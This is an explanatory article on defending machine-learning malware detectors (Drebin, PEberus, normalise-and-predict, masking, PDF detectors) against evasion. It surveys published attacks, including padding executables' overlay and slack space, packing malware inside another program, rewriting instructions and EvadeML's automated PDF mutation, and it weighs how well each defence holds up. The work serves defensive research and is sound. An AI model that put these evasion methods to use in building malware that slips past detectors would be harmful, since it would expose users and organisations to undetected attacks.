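# Defending learned security classifiers with problem-space and feature-space reasoning: how the defences work and how robust they prove

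## Security classifiers and the gap between files and features

A learned security classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to separate malicious objects from harmless ones. Malware detectors apply such classifiers to apps, documents and executables, intrusion detectors to network traffic, and web application firewalls to the queries that reach a website. Most of these systems first turn the object into a list of numbers and then classify the numbers. An attacker changes the app or query itself, which has to keep working, and this changes the numbers. A defence based only on the numbers can therefore guard against changes that nobody could make to a real file, while missing changes that are easy to make.

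Researchers call the set of original objects the problem space and the set of numerical vectors the feature space. The feature mapping φ converts an object z into its feature vector x = φ(z). A scoring function f then reduces x to a single number, and the detector flags the object if that number reaches a threshold τ. Raising τ produces fewer false alarms but more missed malware, so every claim about a detector holds for a particular threshold. Recent papers on Windows executables, such as *PhantomCall* (2026), and on Android apps, such as *DroidBreaker* (2026) by Scano, Soi and colleagues, describe detectors in these terms.

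### From an Android app to a score

Drebin is a convenient example because its φ is simple and researchers have tested attacks and defences on it for years. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed this detector to run on the phone itself. It examines an app's manifest and compiled code without running the app. The manifest declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. From the manifest, Drebin collects hardware components, requested permissions, app components and filtered intents (declarations of the events and requests that a component responds to). From the code, it collects restricted API calls, used permissions, suspicious API calls and network addresses. An API call is a request from the app to the operating system.

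Every item in these eight sets is a text string, for example one for the permission to send SMS messages. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) represent each app as a vector with one position per string, set to 1 if the string occurs in the app and 0 if it does not. The vector does not record how often or where the string occurs.

According to *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), Drebin fills two of its eight feature sets using a dictionary that links API calls to permissions. If it finds a call whose permission the manifest requests, it records that permission as used. If the manifest does not request the permission, it records the call as restricted. Inserting one line of code that calls an API can therefore also change a permission feature.

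The score is a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per string and b is a constant. Strings with positive weights raise the score and strings with negative weights lower it, and Drebin flags an app as malicious when f(x) is zero or more. The weights are set by a support vector machine, a learning method that looks for the dividing plane with the widest margin between malicious and harmless apps. *Android HIV* (2018) reports that in the original test, on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps from 2010 to 2012, Drebin found 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless apps. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) extracted the same features from newer apps and found that they still gave competitive results, though models that use API calls were more effective.

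### Two versions of the attacker's problem

Evasion means changing a malicious object, after the detector's training is over, so that the detector lets it pass. (Corrupting the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning.) Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the attacker's task in two ways. Simplified to a detector with one score, they are:

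- In feature space, find the perturbation δ that minimises f(x + δ), subject to feature-space constraints Ω.
- In problem space, find the sequence of modifications T that minimises f(φ(T(z))), subject to problem-space constraints Γ.

Ω might require every entry to stay at 0 or 1, or allow API-call features to be added but not removed. The attack succeeds if the score drops below the threshold. In the first version, no app with the vector x + δ has to exist. In the second, T(z) is an actual app, and Γ lists the conditions it must meet to be useful to the attacker.

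The feature-space version takes much less computation, which largely explains why so many defences train and test in feature space. When Pierazzi and colleagues built working apps, the search over features took almost no time. Most of the time went on rewriting the code, which usually took under 100 seconds per app but about 33 minutes in the worst cases.

### Why a vector does not lead back to an app

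An attacker could first find a feature vector that evades the classifier, then try to build an app that has it. Something close to this works for images. Different images can have the same features, but the mapping from pixels to features is differentiable, so an attacker can trace a desired change in the score back to individual pixels.

Software offers no such route. Many different apps share one Drebin vector because φ records only the presence of certain strings, so a vector does not identify a single app to build. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes feature extraction from programs as often lossy in this sense. Some vectors are also impossible. Drebin records a permission as used only if the manifest also requests it, so no app can produce a vector with "used" at 1 and "requested" at 0. *Tarallo* (2025) notes that, for detectors that classify sequences of API calls, some points in the feature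 space may likewise have no corresponding executable. Network data has impossible vectors too, such as a traffic record whose total bytes differ from the sum of bytes sent and received. Finally, φ has no gradient to follow, because a string is either in the app or not.

An attacker can still evade the detector without an inverse mapping from features to apps, by editing the app, extracting its features, checking the score, and keeping the edits that helped. Some attackers begin with random edits and learn from the results, while others use the gradient in feature space to choose which edits to try. The missing inverse makes the attack slower and less exact. It also makes the defender's simulation of the attack less exact if the simulation runs only in feature space.

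### What a modified object has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues divide Γ into four kinds of constraint. One kind, available transformations, covers the edits that the attacker can make automatically. For Drebin, Demontis and colleagues consider adding content generally safe, since an extra permission disturbs nothing and new strings can go in code that never runs. Removing content is harder because the malware may need the permission in question, hiding an API call can introduce other suspicious calls, and a mistake can make Android close the app. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore tested an attack that only adds content. Assuming that attackers are limited to additions is less justified now, because the 2026 attack of Scano and colleagues also hides API calls, component names and web addresses, and in their tests the modified apps mostly kept working.

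The second constraint, preserved semantics, requires the modified object to do the same harm as before. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two objects as equivalent if they both pass a chosen set of tests. Scano and colleagues found that earlier Android studies often tested only whether a modified app could be repackaged, installed or launched, although malicious code frequently runs in background services that these tests don't trigger. They compared execution logs and API calls of the original and modified apps on a physical phone, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated its success. For Windows executables, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, split the requirement into three: the file must keep its format, still run and still be malicious.

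Plausibility means the object looks ordinary to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and researchers often justify it by how they built the object, for example by inserting code from real apps.

Robustness to preprocessing is the constraint that an attack must survive steps that involve no machine learning, such as the removal of code that can never run. Demontis and colleagues point out that strings in unused methods disappear if the analysis covers only methods that the app can call. An attack that depends on such strings then fails before classification. Pierazzi and colleagues anticipated this step and disguised their inserted code to make it hard for static analysis to recognise as inactive. The journal version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), replaces this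 constraint with "absent artifacts", which shifts the emphasis to the traces that an attack leaves behind.

A perturbation of an object's features is realisable if some valid edit to the object produces it and preserves the malicious behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no perturbation in the allowed set Ω evades the detector, then no real object does either, provided that Ω contains every realisable perturbation. They also prove that an evading perturbation in Ω guarantees an evading object only if the attacker has a suitable edit for every perturbation in Ω. This condition roughly holds for pixels but generally fails for programs.

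So a feature-space test can in principle show that a detector is robust, but only if Ω is wide enough, and researchers have often set Ω by convenience. One earlier attack on Android detectors changed at most 20 features. Pierazzi and colleagues imposed no such limit when they attacked a hardened version of Drebin, which spreads its weights more evenly so that evasion takes more changes. Evading it did take more changes, but the resulting apps differed little, in size and similar statistics, from those that evaded the ordinary version. This suggests that the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

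### Side-effect features, with an example

Real edits rarely change exactly the features the attacker intended. Inserting an API call, for example, may also require valid parameters and the classes that supply them, and each of these can add strings of its own. The features that change unintentionally are called side-effect features. Pierazzi and colleagues write the modified object's feature vector as x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. Since η is not chosen to help the attacker, it can lower or raise the score.

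Take a linear detector with five features and invented weights, which flags every app that scores 1.5 or more:

| Feature | Weight | Original malware | Two entries set directly | Real code inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS permission | +2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Command execution | +1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advertising library | −1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maps call | −1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Location permission | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
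| **Score** | | **3.5** | **1.3** | **1.6** |
| **Result** | | flagged | missed | flagged |

The feature-space attack sets the two entries with negative weights to 1, which lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.3 and evades the detector. But suppose the code for the maps call also adds the location permission. The real app then scores 1.6, and the detector catches it. A test that used only vectors would have wrongly reported that this edit evades the detector.

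This detector is not robust, because the malware clears the threshold by only 0.1, and adding any other harmless-looking feature with a weight below −0.1 would be enough to evade detection. The margin also depends on the attacker failing to plan for the side effect, and researchers disagree about how well attackers can predict side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that it is generally infeasible to calculate side effects in software exactly in advance. Scano and colleagues reply that for Drebin a simple string-matching procedure shows which features each edit adds or hides. They put the results in a table, with one column per edit, and the attack chooses edits by their total effect on the score. In their three-feature illustration, the edit that looks best in isolation gains nothing because it also adds a suspicious feature that cancels the benefit, so the attacker uses the table to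 choose another edit.

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the edits. Pierazzi and colleagues transplant whole slices of code and everything they depend on, whereas Scano and colleagues insert much smaller pieces. At least for features as simple as Drebin's, a defender should not count on the side effects of an edit to surprise the attacker.

### Attacker knowledge and the basic measures

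Attackers differ in how much they know about the training data, the feature mapping, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and could read the five weights from the table above. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs and has to submit modified apps to learn which additions help. Demontis and colleagues also consider intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the features and trains a substitute model on their own data.

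An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. An attacker can know every weight in the model and still not be adaptive, if they are unaware of a filter that cleans apps before feature extraction. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Demontis and colleagues consider such an attacker unlikely in practice but useful to study, because the result gives an upper bound on the damage less informed attackers could do.

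The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when most inputs are harmless. If 1,000 apps in a million were malicious, a detector with Drebin's original rates would catch 940 of them and raise almost 10,000 false alarms.

Attack success rate is the share of initially detected malicious inputs that evade detection after an attacker modifies them. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has modified. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and an attack gets 450 of those 900 past it, the attack success rate is 50%. The robust accuracy on the malicious files is 45%, assuming the 100 files missed at the start remain missed.

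An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which apps are counted. Pierazzi and colleagues tested 5,952 malicious apps, of which ordinary Drebin detected 5,330 and the hardened version 4,108. The attack succeeded on 100% of the detected apps in both cases, but the hardened detector had already missed 31% of the malware before any attack, against about 10% for the ordinary one. The 100% also excludes apps on which the code-transplantation software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype, which is a reasonable basis for excluding them when asking whether evasion is possible, but less so when estimating how often an attacker with that software would succeed.

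### Where a defence can use the original object

The earliest defence comes before feature extraction, when a program can check the app, refuse it if it is malformed, or rewrite it into a standard form. In the example, removing code that can never run would delete the advertising library and the maps call but leave the location permission in the manifest, so the malware would score 3.8, higher than before the attack. If the attacker has disguised the inactive code well enough, the removal step misses it and the score stays at 1.6.

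A designer who knows how easily anyone can add an advertising library or a maps call might drop both features, but this can cause false alarms on ordinary apps. In the example, a harmless messaging app with the SMS permission, advertising, maps and the location permission scores 0.1. Without the two features it scores 2.3, and the detector flags it. Retraining would shift the remaining weights but could not restore the discarded evidence. It is also not obvious which features would be safe to keep, since *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that an attacker can alter almost any feature from static analysis by padding the malware with useless content.

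In adversarial training, the defender adds modified malware, still labelled malicious, to the training examples. If the modifications exist only as feature vectors, some of the training may go to combinations that no app contains, such as the example's maps call without the location permission. Modifications of real apps include the side effects automatically. *REPLICANT* describes the established way to make them on Android, which is to take self-contained code fragments from harmless apps and record the features that each fragment carries.

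The form of the model can also reflect what attackers can do. A monotone classifier's malicious score never falls when a feature rises, so it would give neither the advertising library nor the maps call a negative weight. Whether this helps depends on the apps as much as on the model, because the guarantee covers only edits that raise features, and hiding an API call lowers one.

Finally, a defender can try to prove that no modification in a given set can change the classifier's decision. Such a proof is called a certificate. In the example, if the attacker can change any feature from 0 to 1 independently, the lowest reachable score is 1.3, so there is no certificate. If the attacker can only add the advertising library, the maps call or both, and the maps call always brings the location permission, the possible scores are 2.5, 2.6 and 1.6. All three exceed the threshold, so the malware is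 certain to be detected if the attacker is limited to these changes. An attacker who could also hide the command execution could lower the score to 0.1.

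## Checking and normalising inputs before features are extracted

Validation and normalisation are separate defences that both come before feature extraction. Validation inspects an object's structure and rejects or flags the object if something looks suspicious. Normalisation rewrites the object so that different versions of the same program reach the feature mapping φ in the same form. If an app contains unused code, a validator would flag the app, while a normaliser would delete the code and let the classifier judge the rest. Intrusion detectors can also validate their inputs, for example by rejecting traffic flows that break domain constraints.

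### PEberus and the 2020 evasion competition

Microsoft's 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition was an unusually realistic test of validation, because independent teams attacked the detectors without being told how they worked. To enter, a detector had to find at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. The organisers checked this on files the entrants had not seen. The attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs to modify. They could see only whether a detector flagged each version they submitted, and the organisers ran the modified programs to check that they still behaved like the originals.

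*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, the detector that won the defenders' track. PEberus targets a weakness in how detectors read Windows executables. These files begin with headers that tell Windows how to load them, followed by sections of code and data. Some files have further data, called the overlay, after the last section. Ling and colleagues explain that Windows does not map the overlay into memory. Sections must also start at regular positions in the file, which can leave padding, called slack space, between them. An attacker can put almost anything in the overlay, the slack space or a new section that the program never uses, and the program will run as before.

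A detector that counts bytes and strings across the whole file counts this material too. Quiring and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between the extracted features and what the computer processes. This gap can be easy to exploit. They cite an earlier attack that evaded the default version of Ember, a research detector trained on more than a million Windows programs, by adding many strings from a harmless Windows file.

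PEberus flags a file if the slack space contains anything other than zeros, if the overlay makes up too large a share of the file, or if two or more non-empty sections are identical. The last check is there because an attacker might add the same harmless content repeatedly. These rules assume that ordinary files have empty slack space, a modest overlay and distinct sections. Quiring and colleagues expect this to hold but do not report how many harmless files break the rules.

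A file that passes these checks goes to six classifiers, and PEberus flags it if any one of them does. Four are decision-tree models based on Ember's features, but they ignore the file's headers because an attacker can easily change entries such as the creation time. Three of these four also stop reading at the file's virtual size, its size once Windows has mapped it into memory, which reduces the overlay's influence. The fifth is a monotone classifier, so adding content can't lower its score, and the sixth uses hand-written signatures of known malware families.

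Requiring an attacker to evade every classifier makes evasion harder, but the classifiers' false alarms add up. If each of six classifiers flagged 0.2% of harmless files, and never the same ones, the combined detector would flag 1.2% and fail the competition's entry test, which allowed at most 1%. PEberus stayed within that limit, but Quiring and colleagues don't give its exact false positive rate.

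### A memory of earlier queries

The last layer of PEberus is a stateful check, one that uses earlier submissions as well as the current file. A black-box attacker may have to submit many slightly different versions of the same program, so PEberus keeps a record of the files it has classified as malware. When the classifiers pass a new file, PEberus compares it with that record, using the distribution of byte values and a related measure of how random the bytes are. It flags the new file if it is close enough to an earlier detection.

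Quiring and colleagues considered also storing harmless-looking files, to detect attackers probing with versions that passed. They decided against it because the organisers might resubmit the same harmless files to check the false positive rate, and each repeat would have looked like an attack. An ordinary company network would presumably have the same problem, since many people install the same programs.

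An attacker can also hide experiments from the defender by running them elsewhere. Competitors in 2020 first tested their files on their own local models, and the most successful team needed only 741 queries. A stateful check is even weaker if the detector runs on users' devices, as Drebin does, because an attacker can obtain a copy and query it without the defender seeing the attempts.

### Which attacks got through

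Five attackers faced PEberus, one other competing detector and a baseline built on Ember. The evasion rate was 23% for PEberus, 58% for the other competitor and 94% for the baseline.

These figures are calculated differently from the attack success rates used so far. The organisers first checked whether a submitted file evaded at least one detector, then whether it still worked. A detector's evasion rate is the share of these working files that got past it, so it averages over strong and weak attackers. The strongest team, which had also built the second-placed detector, got all 50 of its programs past PEberus. It hid each malicious program in encoded form inside another program, which unpacked it when run. PEberus never runs the file, so its checks and classifiers had little to examine.

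Other attacks did much worse. Adding self-signed certificates, which are digital signatures that nobody else has vouched for, succeeded for 18% of the files. An attack that used an automated search to choose content from harmless programs, then added it to the overlay or a new section, produced no successful files. This result is encouraging because PEberus's structural checks look for this kind of attack, but the monotone classifier also resists added content, and three of the Ember models ignore much of the overlay. Quiring and colleagues did not test the system with individual layers removed, so the competition results don't show how much the structural checks contributed or whether the query memory stopped any attacks.

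They also remark that most of the attackers relied on general knowledge of malware rather than systematically attacking the learning model. PEberus's result is good evidence that it resists the attacks people tried in 2020, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an adaptive attacker who knows all its rules.

### Erasing suspicious content instead of rejecting the file

A defender can blank out the unused areas of a file in the copy that the classifier reads, instead of rejecting files that have material there. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Malware Makeover*, a study of neural networks that classify Windows programs from their raw bytes. They overwrote every section that contained no instructions with zeros. An earlier attack, which appends specially chosen bytes to the file, had succeeded at least 98% of the time. After the blanking, its success rate fell below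 15% in every case except malware aimed at a network called Endgame.

The networks still classified 99% of malicious files correctly, but only 93% of harmless ones, and a 7% false positive rate would have disqualified the defence from Microsoft's competition. Blanking also did almost nothing against Lucas and colleagues' own attack, which rewrites the instructions a program runs. One version of the attack still got 92% of malware past a network called MalConv. To resist such an attack, a defender has to handle the many ways of writing the same program, which is the purpose of normalisation.

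### Normalise-and-predict

In *Robust Learning against Logical Adversaries*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) worked out when normalisation guarantees robustness and what its drawbacks are. They begin with a relation R, the set of pairs (x, z) for which an attacker can rewrite x as z in one step. The attacker can chain any number of steps, and x →* z means that z is reachable from x in this way.

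A classifier f is robust at x if f(z) = f(x) for every z with x →* z. It is robust everywhere if and only if it gives the same label to both members of every pair in R. This is because a chain of rewrites can change the label only if some single rewrite in it does, and a single rewrite that changes the label is already a successful attack.

The possible inputs can be treated as points in a graph, with an arrow for every permitted rewrite. Any inputs that arrows connect, even indirectly and whichever way the arrows point, must share a label. Wang and colleagues' normalise-and-predict method enforces this by choosing one representative for each connected group. The normaliser N converts every input x to its representative N(x). The defender trains the classifier f on these representatives and, at test time, uses f(N(x)) as the answer. If x and z are in the same group, then N(x) = N(z), so they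 receive the same answer. This holds whatever the classifier has learned, even against a white-box attacker who knows the normaliser.

Normalisation guarantees only that the classifier gives the same answer for every version of an input, and that answer may be wrong. If the classifier fails to detect the representative version, it will fail to detect all the others too.

### An example with two interchangeable API calls

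Many Windows API calls have two versions, one for single-byte text and one for wide-character text. Suppose a linear detector has a feature for each version of a file-opening call and a third for writing to another program's memory. The invented weights are +1.2 for the single-byte call, −0.4 for the wide call and +1.4 for the memory write, and the detector flags scores of 1.5 or more.

The normaliser replaces the first two features with one merged feature, which is 1 if the program uses either version of the call. Suppose retraining gives the merged feature a weight of +0.3 and leaves the memory write's weight at +1.4.

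| Program | Single-byte call | Wide call | Memory write | Score before | Merged feature | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.6, flagged | 1 | 1.7, flagged |
| Malware, call swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0, missed | 1 | 1.7, flagged |
| Malware, both calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2, flagged | 1 | 1.7, flagged |
| Harmless debugger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0, passed | 1 | 1.7, flagged |
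| Harmless text editor | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4, passed | 1 | 0.3, passed |

Swapping the calls no longer gets the malware past the detector, but the detector now raises a false alarm on the debugger, which writes to another program's memory for legitimate reasons. The original detector passed the debugger because malware authors in its training data happened to prefer the single-byte call.

However, the debugger has exactly the same features as the malware with the swapped call. Any detector that uses these three features and passes the debugger must also pass that malware. So normalisation has given up accuracy that an attacker could have exploited anyway.

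### When normalising costs accuracy

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. A set of inputs is an equivalence group if the attacker can turn any member into any other. Merging each group into one representative never lowers the best robust accuracy that a classifier can achieve. It may lower accuracy on unmodified inputs, but it need not if all the members of each group have the same true label. The proof allows the classifier to be any function, so it does not guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will find the best one.

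Normalising inputs can reduce accuracy under attack when rewrites work in only one direction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker can turn x, which makes up 2% of inputs, into either z₁ or z₂, which make up 49% each and have different true labels. The attacker cannot turn z₁ and z₂ into each other. A classifier that normalises all three to the same form gets only about half of the inputs right. One that keeps z₁ and z₂ separate is not robust at x, but gets 98% right under attack.

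Adding content is a one-way rewrite. If an attacker can add any API call to any program, every program can eventually become the one that contains every call. A classifier whose label never changes under additions must therefore give every program the same label. For this reason, Wang and colleagues normalise only the swaps between equivalent calls and use adversarial training against additions. A monotone classifier avoids the problem because it protects only the malicious label, so additions can still change a harmless file's label to malicious.

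### How it compared with adversarial training

For their malware experiment, Wang and colleagues used an existing set of 34,995 malicious and 19,696 harmless Windows programs, with one feature for each of 22,761 API calls. They trained and tested on 19,000 programs of each kind. They found interchangeable calls from patterns in the names, such as the same function in different system libraries, or versions that differ only in a suffix. They grouped these calls into about 2,000 groups, the largest with 23 calls.

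They then compared four detectors with the same neural network design. The first had no defence, the second had adversarial training against additions only, and the third had it against both additions and swaps. The fourth used merged features against swaps and adversarial training against additions. The third detector was trained on the faster attack in the table below. The slower attack searches each group of equivalent calls more thoroughly and takes hours, which is too long for training.

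| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Missed, faster attack | Missed, slower attack | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Trained on additions | 6.4% | 89.9% | 75.8% | 10.7% |
| Trained on additions and swaps | 5.8% | 6.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Merged features, trained on additions | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for normalisation. Both detectors had a defence against the same rewrites and did about equally well against the faster attack. Against the slower one, the detector that relied on adversarial training alone missed 27.9% of malware, while the one with merged features missed 5.5%. Merging the features removes the swaps altogether, whereas adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks that the defender has the resources to simulate.

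Merging features also makes training faster. A program that uses 10 calls, each available in three versions, can be written in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways even if it uses only one version of each. Merged features represent all of these with one vector. The combined method took about half a second per 100 training examples, compared with more than five seconds for adversarial training on additions and swaps.

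The experiment has important limitations. The attacks changed feature vectors, and nobody rebuilt working programs from the results. In a real program, replacing a single-byte call with its wide version also means converting the text passed to it, so some of the swaps may be harder than the test assumes. However, the attacks did not include hiding a call from the detector, which the 2026 attack by Scano and colleagues does on Android. Hiding every call in a group would set the merged feature to 0, which the guarantee does not cover. Even the undefended detector flagged 10% of harmless files. The defence added only about two percentage points, but all four detectors were far above the 1% that Microsoft's competition required.

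### What happens when a rewrite is missing from the list

The guarantee covers only the rewrites in R. The published version of the work, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* by Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, also tests attacks outside that guarantee. The task is to identify which of 204 programmers wrote a piece of C++ code, using 1,632 files from a programming contest. Although this is not malware detection, the attack rewrites actual source code, and the attacker has full knowledge of the normaliser.

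The attack had 42 kinds of rewrite, such as replacing one type of loop with another. Wang and colleagues wrote a normaliser for the 35 that were easiest to handle. It gives each file a score based on features like the number of "for" loops, then applies rewrites that lower the score until no rewrite lowers it further. Every rewrite it uses is reversible, so the result is always equivalent to the original. However, the procedure is a heuristic and doesn't always convert equivalent files to the same form.

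| Share of files attributed correctly | Unprotected | Adversarial training | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Adaptive attack, 35 rewrites | 21.1% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive attack, all 42 rewrites | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% |

For one type of neural network, normalisation lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points on unmodified files and raised it by 50 points under the attack it was designed to counter. Leaving seven rewrites out of the normaliser then reduced accuracy under attack from 71.2% to 49.9%, and Wang and colleagues observe that the attack's search mostly ended up using those seven. With a random forest, the same omission reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 37.3%.

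Normalisation still did much better than adversarial training, but the comparison was not entirely even. Adversarial training was so slow that the researchers had to use a weakened attack in the training loop, and it still took more than 20 days, while normalising added less than 12 hours. The adversarially trained model was right about 60% of the time against the weakened attack and 30.8% against the full one. The slowness is a real weakness, since any defender would face the same computing demands, but the gap might well be smaller if there were a faster attack to train on.

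A program can learn to undo disguises, so that nobody has to write the list by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection* (2022) describes a normaliser that Sewak and colleagues trained by trial and error to turn disguised malware back into a common base form. An existing detector then caught 60% of the variants it had previously missed. That is a useful gain, but 40% still went undetected, and there is no proof that a learned normaliser will turn equivalent programs into the same form.

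### Normalising and masking machine code

Lucas and colleagues tested normalisation on whole executables. Their attack can change instructions in place by replacing them with equivalent ones, using different registers (the processor's small storage slots) or reordering instructions that do not depend on each other. It can also move code to another part of the file and fill the space left behind with instructions that have no effect.

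For the rewrites that leave code in place, Lucas and colleagues defined the normal form as the version whose bytes come first in numerical order. For example, subtracting −32 from a register gives the same result as adding 32, and the normaliser always chooses the addition because its bytes come first. Choosing the lowest bytes one step at a time can miss the normal form, because sometimes two changes together produce an earlier version although each alone produces a later one. The normaliser therefore restarts from random versions of the program. For two programs of moderate size, 2,000 rounds led to the same form every time, but this was too slow for practical use, so the experiment used 10.

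Normalisation cut the share of malicious files that the attack got past the Endgame network from 62% to 3%, and accuracy on unmodified files did not change. However, Lucas and colleagues had created these files to fool the network without the normaliser, so the attacker was not adaptive. Ten rounds of normalisation only approximate the normal form, and an attacker who knew this could look for versions of a file that the normaliser leaves in a state favourable to the attack.

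Moved code is harder to normalise. A normaliser could delete the instructions that have no effect and put the original code back in its place, but Lucas and colleagues abandoned this approach before testing it. An attacker can make the extra instructions depend on a condition that is always false but that the defender cannot easily prove false. The normaliser then has to leave those instructions in because they might matter.

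They turned instead to masking, which replaces a random selection of the instruction bytes with zeros. The masked copy would not run, but only the classifier reads it. The idea came from observing that random changes to a program rarely fool the networks. Evasion takes a carefully chosen combination of changes, which masking is likely to disrupt. Masking 25% of the instruction bytes cut the strongest attack's success rate from 83–100%, depending on the network and file type, to 0–20%. The Endgame network still classified 94% of unmodified files correctly. Masking fewer bytes gave weaker protection, and masking more caused a significant loss of accuracy.

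Here too the attack did not take the defence into account, so the figure of 0–20% applies to an attacker who is unaware of the masking. Lucas and colleagues expect that an adaptive attacker could optimise a file to evade detection on average over many random masks, as others have done with images that must fool a classifier from various angles, but they did not run this attack.

In their survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) concluded that cleaning inputs works against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the detector but not against white-box attackers. Normalise-and-predict is an exception as long as the attacker uses only the listed rewrites. The survey also found that effective defences often depend on knowing which modifications the attacker can make, and the seven missing rewrites illustrate why.

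### When the detector and the operating system read a file differently

All these defences need a parser, a program that locates a file's headers, sections and instructions. Windows has its own parser, and the two may read a malformed or unusual file differently. If the detector's parser stops at an error that Windows ignores, the features will describe only part of the program that runs. A validator might then check the wrong region for slack space, and a normaliser might rewrite something that is not code.

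PEberus cuts a file off at its virtual size, which only makes sense if the detector calculates that size the same way Windows does and if nothing beyond it matters. But a running program can open its own file and read the overlay, where many installers store the files they unpack. One of the Ember models in PEberus reads the whole file, which offers some protection if the cut is in the wrong place.

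Network security has a more thorough solution. Wang and colleagues trace normalisation to intrusion detection in the early 2000s, where the normaliser sat in the path of the traffic and passed on the rewritten packets, so the detector and the receiving computer worked from the same data. A defender could do the same with executables by running the normalised file instead of the original. The rewriting must preserve what the program does, so this could work for the byte-ordering method of Lucas and colleagues but not for masking or blanking. Rewriting a signed program would also invalidate its digital signature.

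If the parser fails completely on a file, the defender must either reject it, which blocks any harmless program with the same defect, or pass it on unnormalised, which gives attackers a way around the defence.

### Harmless files with unusual structure

Harmless software with no defects can still break a validator's rules. An installer with a large overlay may look just like a padded malicious file to PEberus, whose overlay check measures only the overlay's share of the file. A stricter limit would catch smaller additions but flag more installers. PEberus had to stay below 1% false positives on the organisers' files, so its limits suit that collection, and a software company or a laboratory with specialised tools might see quite different results.

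Lucas and colleagues raise a related problem with detecting rewritten code. Their attack adds only 1–5% to a file's size and increases the number of jump instructions by a median of 7%, so there is little to notice. The techniques behind it were also originally a security measure. Some developers shuffle the code of harmless programs so that an intruder can't predict where a given instruction will be, and a validator that flagged every sign of shuffling would flag their programs too.

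## Choosing features an attacker cannot change without breaking the malware

Validation and normalisation do not change which features the detector uses. A designer can also look for features that the malware needs in order to work, so that an attacker who changes them disables the malware. PDFs are convenient for testing this idea because researchers have software that automatically edits malicious PDFs and checks whether they still do harm.

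In *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues looked for features that an attacker cannot change without breaking the malware, and used them to harden a PDF malware detector. Their 2019 paper, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, extended the work to more detectors and more attacks.

### Detectors that read structure and detectors that read content

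A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to each other. The references form a tree, and an object's structural path is the route to it from the root. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document.

SL2013, a detector from 2013, classifies PDFs by their structural paths. Each of its 6,087 features is 1 if a particular path occurs in the file and 0 if it doesn't. Its designers started with over 9 million paths and kept those that occurred in at least 1,000 of about 659,000 PDFs. SL2013 classified 99.8% of its original test files correctly. Its successor, Hidost, merges some of the paths into shared features.

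PDFrate is a content-based detector that counts features such as fonts, pages and script keywords, measures the lengths and positions of objects, and reads metadata such as the author and creation date. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) describes it as an online service that estimated how likely a submitted PDF was to be malicious.

An edit can affect one kind of detector much more than the other. In an example from *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), adding ordinary pages to a malicious PDF raised its font count from 0 to 70 and lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. PDFrate had learned that files without fonts are suspicious, but only because malware authors rarely include text. Extra pages affect SL2013 only if they introduce a path that the file did not already have.

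### How EvadeML edits a PDF and checks the result

Xu and colleagues built EvadeML, an automated black-box attack guided by the detector's scores. It starts with a malicious PDF that the detector catches and makes 48 randomly edited copies. For each object in a copy, there is a small chance that EvadeML deletes it, replaces it with an object from a harmless PDF, or inserts such an object after it. EvadeML then keeps the most promising copies and edits them again, repeating the process for up to 20 generations.

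Many of these edits break the malware, so EvadeML opens every copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records what the document does. If the copy looks up the same internet hosts and requests the same web addresses as the original, EvadeML counts it as still malicious. It replaces any copy that fails this test. Xu and colleagues decided against faster tools that only look for malicious code in the file, because such code can be present without running.

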